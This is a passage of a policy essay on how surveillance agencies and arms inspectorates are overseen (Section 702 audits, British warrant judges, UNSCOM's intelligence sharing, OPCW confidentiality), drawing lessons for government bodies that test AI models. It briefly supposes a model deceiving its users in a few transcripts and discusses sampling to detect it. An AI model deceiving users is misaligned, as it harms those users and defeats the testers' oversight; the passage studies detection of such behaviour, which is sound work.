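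Some of this was carelessness made more likely by the software. According to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, FBI staff often searched several databases at once, and the system included the Section 702 data unless they opted out. This default does not explain the donor search, for which the analyst had a reason, but an inadequate one.

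Outsiders could find the improper searches because the FBI had to keep records. In 2018 Congress required the agencies to log every term they used to search for an American. The FBI proposed to log its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans, which would have made an audit much harder. The FISC rejected this, an appeals court agreed in 2019, and the FBI gave in. Justice Department lawyers visited field offices, read samples of the logs and asked staff to justify particular searches. They reported violations to the FISC, which described them in its opinions.

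Without this kind of audit, an agency can miss its own violations. The FBI's power to open an "assessment", a preliminary inquiry that requires no evidence of a crime, has no such audit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the FBI relied on its staff to report their own violations of the rules on assessments. The bureau told GAO (2026) that self-reporting probably undercounted the violations.

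Even with logs, the system was slow. The public learned about the searches for protesters almost three years after the protests. The people the FBI had searched for could not complain in the meantime, because nobody had told them.

### Fewer searches

The FBI changed its software in summer 2021 so that staff had to opt in to search Section 702 data. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval for "batch jobs" of 100 or more search terms, since one bad decision about a batch could produce thousands of improper searches. In April 2024 Congress wrote these reforms into law and made them stricter. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve almost every search for an American in advance, and the person searching must first write down the reason. A search for a politician or journalist needs the approval of the FBI's deputy director. The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within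 180 days. Managers' bonuses depend partly on whether their offices follow the rules. According to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, staff involved in an improper search immediately lose access to the raw data pending a review.

The FBI used 119,383 search terms for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 94% over three years. The often-quoted figures for 2021 are less useful because the bureau had not yet removed duplicates from its count, and one employee ran almost all of the roughly 3.2 million searches counted in the first half of that year while looking for American victims of a Russian cyber threat.

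Compliance has also improved. Justice Department auditors found that 98.66% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules in the year after the 2024 law. In *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), the department's inspector general concluded that the widespread violations had apparently stopped. But the inspector general had looked at only one year and could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

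The safeguards may also deter searches that the FBI ought to run. Justice Department officials told PCLOB's staff that some employees were tired of audits or afraid of punishment for an honest mistake. The officials also had anecdotal evidence that some employees were reading the data by hand instead of searching it. That is inefficient and could be worse for privacy, since an agent may read many people's messages to find one person's.

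Limiting the purpose of searches proved harder than logging them. From 2018, the FBI needed a court order to read the results of searches for Americans made purely to get evidence in certain ordinary criminal cases. By September 2023 it had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases that required it. In 2024 Congress replaced this rule with a ban on searches solely for evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that the government must preserve or disclose in litigation. The FBI ran 1,081 searches for Americans under the litigation exception in 2025, up from 113 the year before. ODNI attributes such changes to the number and type of court cases. That may explain the increase, but an auditor should still examine a nearly tenfold rise in one year.

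### The ruling the government kept secret

In March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year, but objected to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records, according to a Wired report summarised by the privacy site VPNLab.io in *Senators* (2026). Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had described a similar "filter function" in the FBI's main system for this data. They thought the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the results largely overlapped with those of the employee's original search.

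The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but the filters make the official figures less reliable. If employees could find an American's messages without creating a record, the count of 7,413 and the compliance rate might both leave out those searches. The Justice Department audits every search that the FBI identifies as a search for an American, but it cannot audit those the FBI fails to identify.

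The law requires the government to review important FISC opinions within 180 days and publish as much of them as it can. For this ruling, that period ended on 13 September. The government had still not published it later that month, when Baratta (2026) reported on the delay in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. Outsiders cannot judge that accusation without the ruling, but officials had an obvious reason to delay because they were asking Congress to renew the surveillance at the same time.

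### The law lapses and collection continues

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Guariglia's *Keep Pushing* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that Congress first extended it by ten days, which gave more time to lawmakers who wanted the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. A later extension ran until 12 June. The House failed to pass another one (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the law lapsed.

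The surveillance did not stop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), court orders and instructions to companies that were in force on 12 June remain valid until they expire, and the FISC continues to supervise them. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target.

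Days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. An expiry date is meant to force the executive to come back to Congress, but it works only if the president has no other claim to the same power.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. Some members wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed it. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two leading Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew the law before the new Congress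 met. On 4 December *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, still described the law as lapsed.

The main dispute is over warrants. Officials fear that waiting for a judge would make the FBI miss an attack, and they can point to how much they rely on the programme. According to PCLOB's staff, 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 drew on it. Supporters of a warrant requirement reply that a supervisor in the same bureau is a poor substitute for a judge. In 2024, a warrant amendment failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

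### Britain's two approvals

A British minister usually cannot authorise intrusive surveillance alone. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, MI5, the domestic security service, applies to the home secretary for a warrant. If the home secretary agrees that the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, reviews the decision before the warrant takes effect. In an emergency, the minister can issue the warrant before this review, but a commissioner must review it within three working days and can cancel it.

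The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges. The commissioner's inspectors can visit the agencies, examine their records and computer systems, and require staff to help them. The commissioner reports every year to the prime minister, who must publish the report but can leave out sensitive passages.

Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain free of charge to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. It can read secret files, cancel warrants, order agencies to destroy data and award compensation. Complainants do not need proof, which they could rarely get. But the tribunal often hears the agency's evidence in their absence, and those who lose may never learn whether the agency was watching them.

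The American court mostly approves general rules, whereas the British judges review warrants, but Britain also has "bulk" warrants, which narrow this difference. Each can cover the data of a great many people, and a judge who approves one must trust the agency to handle the data properly afterwards.

The judicial commissioners had approved warrants on the strength of MI5's assurances about its data safeguards, and those assurances were wrong. In February 2019 MI5 told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Lord Justice Fulford, about serious problems in one of its computer systems. It had lost track of where some of its data was, who could copy it and whether anyone had deleted it on time. Fulford concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully, and he placed its use of that data under closer supervision than usual, which he called "special measures".

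Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took the case to the tribunal. It ruled in January 2023 that MI5 had broken the rules since late 2014, and that the Home Office had enough warning by December 2016 to ask questions but did not ask them. Some of the home secretaries' warrants were therefore unlawful, but the tribunal declined to cancel any of them or award compensation.

Britain's system produced a frank public finding against a security service, which most countries' systems could not do. But MI5 reported the failure itself, more than four years after it began. Inspectors had visited regularly without finding it. Judges reviewing an application see what the agency chooses to include, and inspectors following the paperwork may not notice an unofficial copy on another server. In 2025 the High Court found that MI5 had also given false evidence in a case about one of its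 informants, and called the agency's internal investigations into this seriously deficient.

### Who can remove the checker

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has five seats and needs three members to make formal decisions. On 27 January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. The board could no longer start new investigations or approve reports as a body. In 2023 the three Democrats had been the majority that recommended, over Williams's dissent, that the FBI get court approval before reading the results of its searches for information about Americans.

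PCLOB's staff published their report on Section 702 in April 2026 under a policy for periods when the board has too few members. The report is detailed and includes figures that the agencies might have preferred to keep quiet. But no properly constituted board voted on it, and Williams was the only member listed. Congress received it days before Section 702 was due to expire, without the views of the people most likely to criticise the programme.

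Felten and LeBlanc sued over their removal. The statute gives members six-year terms but does not specify when the president may remove them. Under an earlier version, members served at the president's pleasure, but in 2007 Congress deleted those words and made the board an independent agency. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful, partly because a board that reviews the president's surveillance could not do its job if the president could dismiss its members for disagreeing. The government argued that a president must control the executive branch and that Congress had not clearly protected these members. An appeals court suspended Walton's order that summer while it considered the case, so neither member went back to work.

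Inspectors general had clearer protection, but it helped them little. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. Trump dismissed about 17 by email in January 2025 without doing either. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. Trump did not dismiss the Justice Department's inspector general, whose office was able to finish its review of the FBI's searches.

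An agency can also undermine its overseers without removing any of them. From 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's torture of prisoners after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read its files in a CIA building, on computers the agency supplied. The staff found an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms. In January 2014 the agency told the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, that it had searched the staff's part of the network to find out how they had obtained the review.

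The CIA's director, John Brennan, publicly denied that the agency had hacked the Senate's computers. A CIA lawyer had also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime. In July the agency's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly entered the committee's part of the network, and that the lawyer's request had relied on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. A review board he appointed then recommended against disciplining any of the five, and the Justice Department prosecuted no one on either side.

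The committee still published a summary of its findings that December. It could do so because it had its own staff and budget, and a chair the CIA could not dismiss. A less powerful investigator might have given up when the agency raised the possibility of prosecution.

### What AI overseers could borrow

Logged access is the easiest of these protections to copy. An AI overseer could require its staff to write down a reason before they open a transcript, an internal company document or a model without safeguards, and an outside auditor could check the reasons. The most dangerous material should be out of reach by default, so that nobody opens it by accident in an ordinary search. The search filters show that the log also has to cover every way of reaching the material. If officials can export a folder of transcripts to another system, a complete log of the first system will miss most of what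 happens after the export. Auditors could test for this by planting harmless marked files and checking whether the log records each time someone opens one.

A log of this kind doesn't need to contain the jailbreaks themselves. Most audits need only a record that a named official opened file 212 on Tuesday to check a score, and that record is of little use to a thief. The overseer could keep the file in a separate store that the auditor opens only when the official's reason looks doubtful.

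Limits on how the FBI could use data worked only once somebody else examined each search. The American system also limits which data agencies can access, and this may be more useful to an AI overseer. The FBI receives only the data that relates to its own national security investigations, and each agency may search only its own holdings. A government could likewise give a health agency the results of a model's biological tests but not its hacking tests, so that officials there could not misuse the hacking results. Limiting access does less to restrain an agency like the NSA, which runs the American hacking tests and so has the results from the start.

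Judges would be better suited to rare, serious decisions than to routine tests. A government could require a judge's approval before an overseer copies a model's weights, gives an unprotected model to a military unit, or makes a developer switch off its own logs. There are few frontier developers, so a handful of judges could manage the work. They would need technical advisers, as the British commissioners have. MI5's failures suggest that they also need inspectors who can examine the servers, because a judge who sees only the application will not catch a careless official's honest mistakes.

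Protected tenure is harder to arrange in the United States than in Britain. The British commissioner serves a fixed term, which the government generally cannot end early unless both Houses of Parliament agree. American courts might not let Congress give the head of an executive watchdog the same protection. Congress could instead use GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed by Congress but not by the president. However, the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove cannot exercise executive power. GAO could therefore read an overseer's logs and report an abuse, but it could not order the overseer to stop. Federal judges, who have life tenure, could issue that order.

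Reports to legislators are useful if they include figures that show changes over time. The yearly count of searches showed outsiders both the fall in searches since 2022 and the sudden growth in use of the litigation exception. An AI overseer could publish how many times it obtained an unprotected model, how often it shared results with another agency, and how many requests a judge refused. None of those figures would help an attacker. Legislators' investigators would also need their own computers, so that the overseer could not monitor them as the CIA monitored the Senate's staff.

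A developer knows that a government has tested its model and can complain about how officials behaved, whereas a person whose name the FBI has searched for will probably never find out. This advantage shrinks when the rules are secret, as they are under the American testing framework. The public doesn't share it, because people outside government and the developer cannot see what officials do with a model after the test.

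### Whether secret oversight ratifies what it reviews

Critics of the FISC think secret review mostly makes surveillance look lawful. From 1979 to 2012 the court approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11. It normally heard only from the government. Judges who regularly meet the same officials and read their accounts of serious threats may come to share the officials' view of what is reasonable. If an abuse is exposed, the agency can reply that a court had approved the programme.

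Some of these criticisms are too simple. A low rejection rate can mean that officials withdraw or rewrite weak applications. Walton, then the FISC's presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that the court had required substantial changes to about 24% of applications over three months. The court also forced the FBI to mark which of its searches were for Americans, and the public knows about improper searches mainly from the court's opinions.

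The telephone records programme is much harder to defend. From 2006 the FISC repeatedly allowed the NSA to collect records of nearly all Americans' calls, under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The public found out in 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders. PCLOB, which then had all its members, concluded within months that the law did not authorise the programme and that the programme had not made a concrete difference in any terrorism investigation the board examined. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court, which heard both sides in public, also ruled the programme unlawful.

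Courts have divided in the same way over searches. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that an ordinary appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in December 2024 supported the argument that a search for an American needs a warrant or a recognised exception to the warrant rule. The FISC has rejected that argument. It may be right, and other appeals courts have agreed that the collection itself is lawful. But the FISC's judges, who were the most comfortable with the programme, usually heard only the government's case.

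Congress has tried to fix this by bringing in someone to oppose the government. Since 2024 the FISC has had to appoint at least one outside lawyer or expert to the yearly review of Section 702, and some members of Congress may attend its hearings. In the March 2026 ruling, an early test of these changes, the court reportedly found a serious problem with the filters but still approved another year of surveillance. Critics can say the court merely ratified what the agencies were doing, while defenders can reply that it identified a fault and let a valuable programme continue while the agencies fixed it. The published opinion would probably settle which description is fairer, but the government decides when to publish it.

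A court that reviewed AI overseers could avoid part of the problem, because the developer could usually appear and argue against the government. But if a developer is happy for the NSA to use its unprotected model against foreign networks, neither side has a reason to tell the judge about the risks to anyone else, so the court would need a lawyer to represent the public. The 180-day publication deadline has no automatic penalty, so officials lost nothing by missing it. Congress could end the overseer's authority to receive new models on the day a ruling became overdue, which would give officials who wanted the next model a reason to publish the ruling.

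## Arms inspectors and the intelligence services behind them

Unlike surveillance agencies, which are supposed to spy within limits that judges and auditors enforce, arms inspectors are not supposed to spy at all. Governments let them into weapons factories and military bases on that condition. But inspectors often depend on other governments for staff, equipment and tips, and those governments' intelligence services want to see the same places.

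In April 1991, after the war over Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. UNSCOM could search anywhere without notice. Amorim's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), which presents a UN review of the inspections, reports that UNSCOM accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles and eliminated, or certified the elimination of, more than 88,000 chemical munitions. UNSCOM also became a source of intelligence for the United States, an example of mission creep.

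### Why UNSCOM borrowed

Many Security Council members expected UNSCOM's work to take no more than a year and planned to fund it with voluntary contributions. UNSCOM's spokesman explained in Buchanan's *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001) that France gave protective suits, Britain computers, the United States laboratory equipment and Germany helicopter support. Governments also lent the professional staff and kept paying their salaries. An inspector from the British army, for example, kept an army salary and got about $100 a day from the UN for hotels and other local costs. The UN paid salaries only to support staff, such as secretaries and travel clerks.

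UNSCOM was short of money for years. It received about $60 million from frozen Iraqi assets, which lasted three or four years, and then relied mainly on gifts from Gulf states. Its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, complained that he spent much of his time raising funds.

Borrowing staff from governments was practical, because most people who knew how to take apart a nerve-gas warhead already worked for one. But UNSCOM had little way of knowing what other instructions a borrowed technician had.

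### The radio intercepts

In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. UNSCOM then realised how systematically Iraq was hiding what remained. The security forces that hid the weapons also protected Saddam, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for communications about the weapons would also hear communications about Saddam's security.

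The fullest account of what followed is a Washington Post report of 8 January 1999, reproduced by Klevnas in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial radio scanners and recorders around Iraq. They sent the recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States for decoding. The decoded messages came back too late to catch anyone moving weapons, but the inspectors learned from them how Iraq hid things.

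In March 1998 the United States took over the interception, replacing the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent messages by satellite to the NSA. Officials said this was safer for the inspectors, whom Iraq might have caught with the scanners. Only UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy could see the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied only partial ones. Washington kept the rest, including material that might help it destabilise Saddam's government. UNSCOM had no independent way to check what it was missing.

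Ekeus had faced this problem before the takeover. In September 1996 he complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had been "denied access to the data" from three of its own collection missions, according to a memo Gellman quotes in *UNSCOM colluded with US*.

### What officials admitted and denied

Butler denied the story when it broke on 6 January 1999. A spokesman for Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, said Annan had "only rumours" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999). American officials confirmed the intercepts within two days.

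They defended the operation by saying that UN resolutions called on governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and that any other intelligence it produced was a bonus. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* adds their argument that Iraq was to blame for using the same people to guard its weapons and its president. This is a reasonable defence of collecting the messages, but not of keeping those unrelated to weapons. A White House spokesman later said that nobody had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to change Iraq's regime. But in January officials had told the Post that the material Washington kept was of little value in its campaign against the Iraqi government, which suggests that somebody had at least considered using it that way.

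On 2 March the Post reported a separate operation. UNSCOM watched distant sites through video cameras, and American technicians had installed the equipment that sent the pictures to Baghdad. According to the newspaper, they hid antennas in it to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out that, unlike with the radio intercepts, UNSCOM did not know about this operation and the information had nothing to do with banned weapons. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing of such an operation, and American spokesmen would not comment directly. The report is plausible and specific, but it relies on unnamed officials and documents, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the radio intercepts.

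Sources also disagree about whether spies served on the inspection teams. The Post's sources insisted that no American inspector reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels. But FAIR, an American media watchdog, quotes a New York Times report from the same week in which American officials said that spies had worked undercover on the teams. Scott Ritter, a former inspector who had proposed the scanners, claimed that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organised it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* notes that he did not offer proof of all his claims.

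Iraq complained for years that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence, and for a time it barred American inspectors. The complaint was at least partly true, although Iraq was hiding weapons programmes and had a strong motive to invent it.

The inspections had ended for other reasons, after Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998 and UNSCOM left in December, just before American and British air strikes. But the revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM to go back. The Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC in December 1999, and UNMOVIC did not start work in Iraq until late 2002. During the gap in inspections, Iraq resumed work on banned missiles, according to UNMOVIC's review, *Observations and Lessons Learned*.

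### How the successor changed staffing and funding

The successor was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by another Swedish diplomat, Hans Blix. Most of its safeguards came from Amorim's panel, which wanted more staff on the UN's own payroll and a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence agencies.

The *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) said that the UN would pay the commission's staff and that the UN Charter would forbid them to take instructions from any government. Hans Blix, the commission's head, could accept experts on a government's payroll only in special circumstances. Governments could pass intelligence only to Blix or to one office under him, and the commission was not to pass any information back.

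The funding changed less than the staffing. Since 1996 UNSCOM had received 0.8% of the money from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, or about $16 million for every $2 billion of oil. UNMOVIC kept this income and used it to employ its own inspectors. A fixed share is a useful protection because no single government can threaten to withhold it.

The changes disrupted staffing. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained on government contracts had to compete for the new jobs.

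The one-way rule also had a gap, because the plan let UNMOVIC talk to intelligence agencies to clarify a tip and to indicate what interested it. If an inspector asks whether anyone has pictures of a particular warehouse, the agency learns that the warehouse matters. Staffing rules cannot stop a government from bugging an office, and Blix later said he suspected the Americans had bugged his. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion, which was too short to show whether its rules would have worked.

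### Confidentiality at the permanent inspectorates

UNSCOM was a temporary body that the Security Council imposed on a defeated country. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are permanent, and most of the states they inspect accepted inspection by treaty. Those states wanted protection for their military and commercial secrets before they signed.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the chemical weapons treaty, lets inspectors ask only for what they need and bars them from recording things they happen to see that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Inspectors may not pass what they learn to any state or outsider, even after they leave the job, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee can read confidential information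 about it.

A state that gives information to the OPCW can classify it as restricted, protected or highly protected, and the level determines how staff must store it and who may read it. The most sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked at the inspected site. The OPCW routinely gives member states the declarations they need to check on each other. The recipients must protect that information at the same level and explain how they handle it if the state it concerns asks.

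If a state alleges a breach of confidentiality, the OPCW's director-general must investigate promptly. The director-general can discipline the employee responsible and, in a serious case, lift the immunity that protects international officials from prosecution. The organisation itself is not liable, so a state whose secrets leak cannot claim damages from it.

A separate commission handles breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. It first met in September 1997, with 20 members elected for two years (OPCW, *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission*, 1997). At its 2024 meeting, it practised conciliation and arbitration on an invented dispute (OPCW, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2024). An AI overseer could easily set up a similar panel in advance, with members and rules in place so that it can start work on the day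 of a leak.

The IAEA's statute likewise forbids its staff to take instructions from governments or disclose industrial secrets. The agency has no comparable commission, and disputes go to its board or to arbitration. States can also reject individual inspectors, which lets them keep out suspected spies but is easy to abuse. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

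The OPCW has used its procedure for confidentiality breaches. In 2018 a suspected chlorine attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a Syrian town. The OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, but in May 2019 an internal assessment that cast doubt on this finding appeared on a website. The director-general started an inquiry two months later, and the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) gives the results. Outside investigators interviewed 29 witnesses and concluded that two former inspectors had deliberately broken the confidentiality rules.

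That finding is much stronger than a newspaper report based on unnamed officials. But the two men declined to take part, and the inquiry was about secrecy and did not settle what happened in Douma. According to a document circulated by the United Nations (2020), one of them insisted he was not a whistleblower and wanted scientists to resolve the dispute. He was accusing the organisation of reaching the wrong conclusions, and its head commissioned the inquiry into the leak. An AI overseer would face the same conflict of interest if it investigated a tester for leaking evidence that it had weakened a report.

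### An inspection under managed access

Managed access lets inspectors check whether a site is breaking the rules without learning its other secrets. The chemical weapons treaty lists methods for doing this when one member demands a surprise inspection of another.

Suppose a government suspects that a drug factory is making nerve agent. The factory has 40 storage rooms, a reactor with a secret design and a valuable recipe.

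1. Inspectors watch the exits so that nobody can remove anything. The company puts away unrelated papers, logs off its computers and covers the reactor with sheets.
2. The company will not open every room, so the inspectors choose 20 of the 40 at random. The company does not know in advance which ones they will pick.
3. They take a sample from a pipe leading out of the reactor. Their instrument compares it only with a library of banned chemicals and the substances those chemicals break down into. It shows whether there is a match and hides everything else, including the recipe.
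4. The inspectors point out that the covered reactor could itself be the illegal equipment. The company has to make a reasonable effort to settle the question another way, for example by letting one inspector look under the sheet without a camera.
5. The report records only facts that bear on the treaty.

If four of the 40 rooms held nerve agent, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of opening at least one of them. If only one room did, the chance would be 50%. Random sampling is therefore much less likely to find a single hidden item than a large hidden stock.

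AI testers often look for rare behavior. If three of a developer's 10,000 transcripts show a model deceiving its users, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has about a 73% chance of missing all three. An automated search of every transcript would be more likely to find them, and a secure enclave could run it without showing the auditor the other transcripts.

Members of the chemical weapons treaty have apparently never demanded one of these surprise inspections, so the procedure has been practiced but never tested against a government determined to cheat.

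### Iran's accusations

In June 2025, just before Israel attacked Iran, Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents and claimed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. Iran also accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of providing a pretext for the attack, which began the day after the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Grossi replied that nobody could believe an agency report had caused the war, and that the report contained little that was new. His reply did not address the claim that the agency had leaked names.

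The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and in early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency's inspectors left the country and could no longer check its stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran ended the agreement two months later, after the agency's board again voted to criticize it.

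The accusations continued after American and Israeli strikes resumed in 2026. In September an Iranian spokesman complained that some countries used the agency's reports to build legal cases against others, according to Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026). This complaint was about how governments use reports they are entitled to read, not about a leak. In November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made the more serious charge that Grossi had shared confidential information with Iran's enemies and was one of their agents, according to Haberler's *İran Atom Enerjisi Kurumu Başkanı, Grossi'yi düşmanla gizli bilgi paylaşmakla suçladı* (2026).

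No independent inquiry has confirmed that the agency leaked anything. In the Iraq case, the accused government admitted the main facts, whereas Iran's case rests on claims by its own officials and on documents that outsiders have not authenticated. Israel has also spied on Iran's nuclear programme for decades and could have learned scientists' names without help from inspectors.

It is hard to tell how much the suspicion itself has limited inspections, because Iran gives other reasons for keeping inspectors out, and a government with something to hide would find the accusation a useful excuse. In August Iran said inspectors could not visit bombed sites without an agreed procedure for wartime, according to Iranian state media outlet PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). By the end of November it was still refusing and wanted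 a condemnation of the strikes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

Suspicion alone can end inspectors' access, because the inspected party decides whether to admit them and does not have to convince a court. Inspectors cannot easily clear themselves, because they would have to show that nobody ever passed on a name, and their own secrecy rules prevent them from publishing most of the evidence. UNMOVIC's review concluded that an inspectorate has to be independent and be "seen to be totally independent".

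### Borrowed experts and shared results in AI testing

Defence laboratories and intelligence agencies have much of the expertise that AI testers need, so testers have the same reason UNSCOM had to borrow it. AISI and CAISI both work with such bodies.

Like Iraq's radio traffic, the transcript of a hacking test has two uses, since it can help both defenders and attackers. Testers cannot collect only the information that helps defenders, so the rules have to limit who receives the transcript and what they may do with it.

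A testing body could adapt UNMOVIC's one-way rule by taking secret questions and expert advice from an intelligence agency and giving back no transcripts, models or jailbreaks. The agency's specialists would still have to see some answers to judge them, but they could do so in the testers' building, on the testers' computers, and leave everything there. They would remember some of what they read, so anyone on loan should also sign the testing body's own secrecy agreement, and the body should employ permanent staff for its most sensitive work. A one-way rule cannot help where the intelligence agency does the testing, as the NSA does in the American hacking tests.

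Oversight bodies should be as careful with software lent by an intelligence agency as they are with lent staff. If the account of the hidden antennas is right, UNSCOM's camera system did its official job while also collecting intelligence for the technicians who maintained it. Testing software from an intelligence agency could likewise send copies of a model's answers elsewhere. Testers should read the code or write their own, and run it on a network that the agency does not control.

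Sharing information with allies creates a further risk. UNSCOM sent its recordings to three countries for decoding and could not check what each of them kept. Suppose a French developer lets AISI test an unreleased model, and AISI sends the results to Washington. The developer might reasonably worry that an American competitor or the NSA will see them, and it could withhold its next model on that suspicion alone. One remedy, based on the OPCW's rules, would be for the developer to agree in advance to each country that receives its results, and for each recipient to protect them at the same level and account for their handling on request.

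Testers should also log every file that leaves the building, so that an auditor can check that they kept these promises. The testing body could publish the names of the agencies that lend it staff and the governments that receive its results. Intelligence agencies may object to the publicity, but if developers first learn of the arrangement from a leak, they will assume there is more to find.
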